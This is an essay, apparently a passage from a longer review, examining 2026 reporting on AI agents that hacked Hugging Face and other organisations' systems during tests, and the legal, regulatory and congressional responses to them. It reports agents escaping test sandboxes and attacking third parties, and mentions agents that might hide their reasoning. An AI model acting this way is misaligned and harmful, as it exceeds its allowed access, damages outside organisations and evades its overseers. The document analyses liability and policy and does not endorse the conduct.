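Whether they *knew* is still debatable. They knew that such a break-in might happen, but perhaps not that the agents were entering this server on this day. Under the department's manual, prosecutors need to prove something closer to the second kind of knowledge. Lawyers usually call ignoring a known risk recklessness. The case for knowledge would be much stronger if an engineer had watched the fourth attack and let it continue.

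Kajunju's argument also has the awkward consequence that careful monitoring of agents creates a record that could later be used to prove a company's knowledge, while a company that monitors its agents badly can say it never knew. Prosecutors could answer that such a company deliberately avoided finding out, but they would have to prove that too.

### Lawsuits, regulators and new laws

The fourth incident matters more in a civil suit for negligence. The victim has to show that the company failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen, and repeated incidents make that easier, as legal experts said in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm, even from a first incident, whether or not it was careless.

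Months before the hacks, Johnson had reported on the drawbacks of relying on courts. His February CyberScoop story, *America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy could cost it the global market*, quoted Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, who predicted that lawsuits would shape liability for AI security failures. She warned that "bad facts make bad law", because a precedent set in one unusual case may work poorly for others.

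Some of Johnson's sources preferred the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could treat agentic hacks as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Deception would require a misleading claim, such as a company promising safeguards that it had switched off. Unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers, which is less obvious when the hack hits another company's server. Others pointed to state regulators or new legislation. Johnson warned that nearly every option had complications that could limit it.

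The FTC and a state have since acted. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The investigation had begun that summer, before Johnson's article. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

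On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Alleging foreseeability avoids the problem Bailey described, because the state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack.

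### Trump's answer to calls for regulation

President Trump resisted new rules throughout September. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He repeated the line on social media a week later, and Johnson (2026) reported in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* that he refused to "stifle Growth" while America was leading China.

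Trump also wrote that the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to". Johnson noted that Trump had made this claim before without giving specifics on enforcement or legal authority. The omission matters because Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said in an interview published ten days later that he would not have used the main hacking law.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the government should not exempt AI labs from liability, because the threat of lawsuits would make them build safer systems. Johnson contrasted this with former President Barack Obama's objection that the country doesn't rely on lawsuits alone to make airlines, drugs or food safe. Bessent's approach also depends on courts accepting a kind of claim they have rarely seen.

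Trump's argument about China is weaker than he made it sound. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that China's mandatory tests slowed model releases at first, with some companies waiting months for approval. China's leading companies still went on to produce models that could compete with American ones. This is evidence against the idea that a country with mandatory testing must fall behind, though it doesn't show that the tests helped.

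Johnson also cited David Sacks on the race with China. The Politico interview he links to dates from May 1, so Sacks was defending the administration's general policy, not responding to the summer's hacks. "Hands-off" is also an imperfect label for that policy. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Anthropic's models were subject to export controls.

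Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump met technology executives at the White House on September 29 and signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents and communications. The executives signed a separate safety accord. According to Roll Call, the accord calls for "layers of controls and audits" but makes each company responsible for its own technology, and Trump described it as "morally binding". A company like Hugging Face could not enforce a moral obligation in court.

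The accord is different from the pre-release testing agreement that Johnson mentioned a week earlier. In October he wrote that the administration had still not published its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the companies promised or what happens if they break the promise.

### The debate in Congress

Johnson's October story covered a letter in which Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for measurable safety standards and much broader independent testing. The standards would cover the places where companies test models, including protections against agents that escape. The main testing body would be the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI renamed. Universities and outside evaluators would also test models, which would reduce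 the companies' control over who investigates them.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said earlier that developers should be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge in the invented fourth incident, though the first might still escape liability.

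Johnson reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) that by December 2, House Democrats were promising investigations and new rules when the next Congress begins in January. The story describes the outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would make companies publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to do research autonomously, and pay civil penalties for violations. Trump ended Executive Order 14110's reporting duties by revoking the order, but only Congress could repeal a statute such as the SAFE AI Act.

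Republicans at the hearing wanted to try existing laws first. Representative Eric Burlison suggested the CFAA, and Johnson himself immediately explained the problem with its intent requirement, which helped readers judge the suggestion. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the hacks came from human decisions: "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives". Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said that companies could not blame the strength of their models for gaps in their own security. Chilson and Frost agreed about who was responsible. The disagreement at the hearing was over whether courts and agencies already have enough power to hold those responsible accountable.

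The headline's focus on Democrats makes the split look more partisan than it is. Republican Celeste Maloy is among the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, and seven of the 26 founding members of a new House AI safety caucus are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Still, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the September hearing stayed closer to Trump's position.

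In his December story, Johnson also wrongly says that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's models did that, while Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations in separate tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

### What the interviews can show

Interviews can show which positions informed people hold and why. Bailey and Kajunju read the same statute and reached different conclusions, for reasons a reader can follow. But a handful of interviews can't show how common a view is. Johnson wrote of "a growing chorus of cybersecurity professionals" who reject the idea of an inevitable catastrophe, but the people he names aren't enough to establish how large the group is or whether it is growing. Kapoor and Narayanan also found that security practitioners largely blamed poor precautions, which makes the claim plausible, although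 they didn't measure it with a survey either.

Johnson didn't interview everyone he quotes. He took Tait's remarks from a social media post, Martin's from an online essay, Coxon's from a television interview and Amodei's from an essay. Guerrero-Saade spoke to CyberScoop and could respond to Coxon and Amodei directly. Several of the officials have left government, so they can speak more freely than serving officials but can't commit the government to anything.

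Johnson's choice of experts also affects which problem looks central. Network security specialists tend to see a badly built sandbox, and lawyers see a gap in a statute. Both are right about the summer's hacks. In one passage, though, Johnson stated as fact his sources' conclusion that most public concerns about the incidents are either "technically impossible" or largely controllable by established security principles. That conclusion depends partly on whether future agents will hide their reasoning, and people who study the behaviour of AI models have more relevant expertise on that question than security specialists or lawyers.
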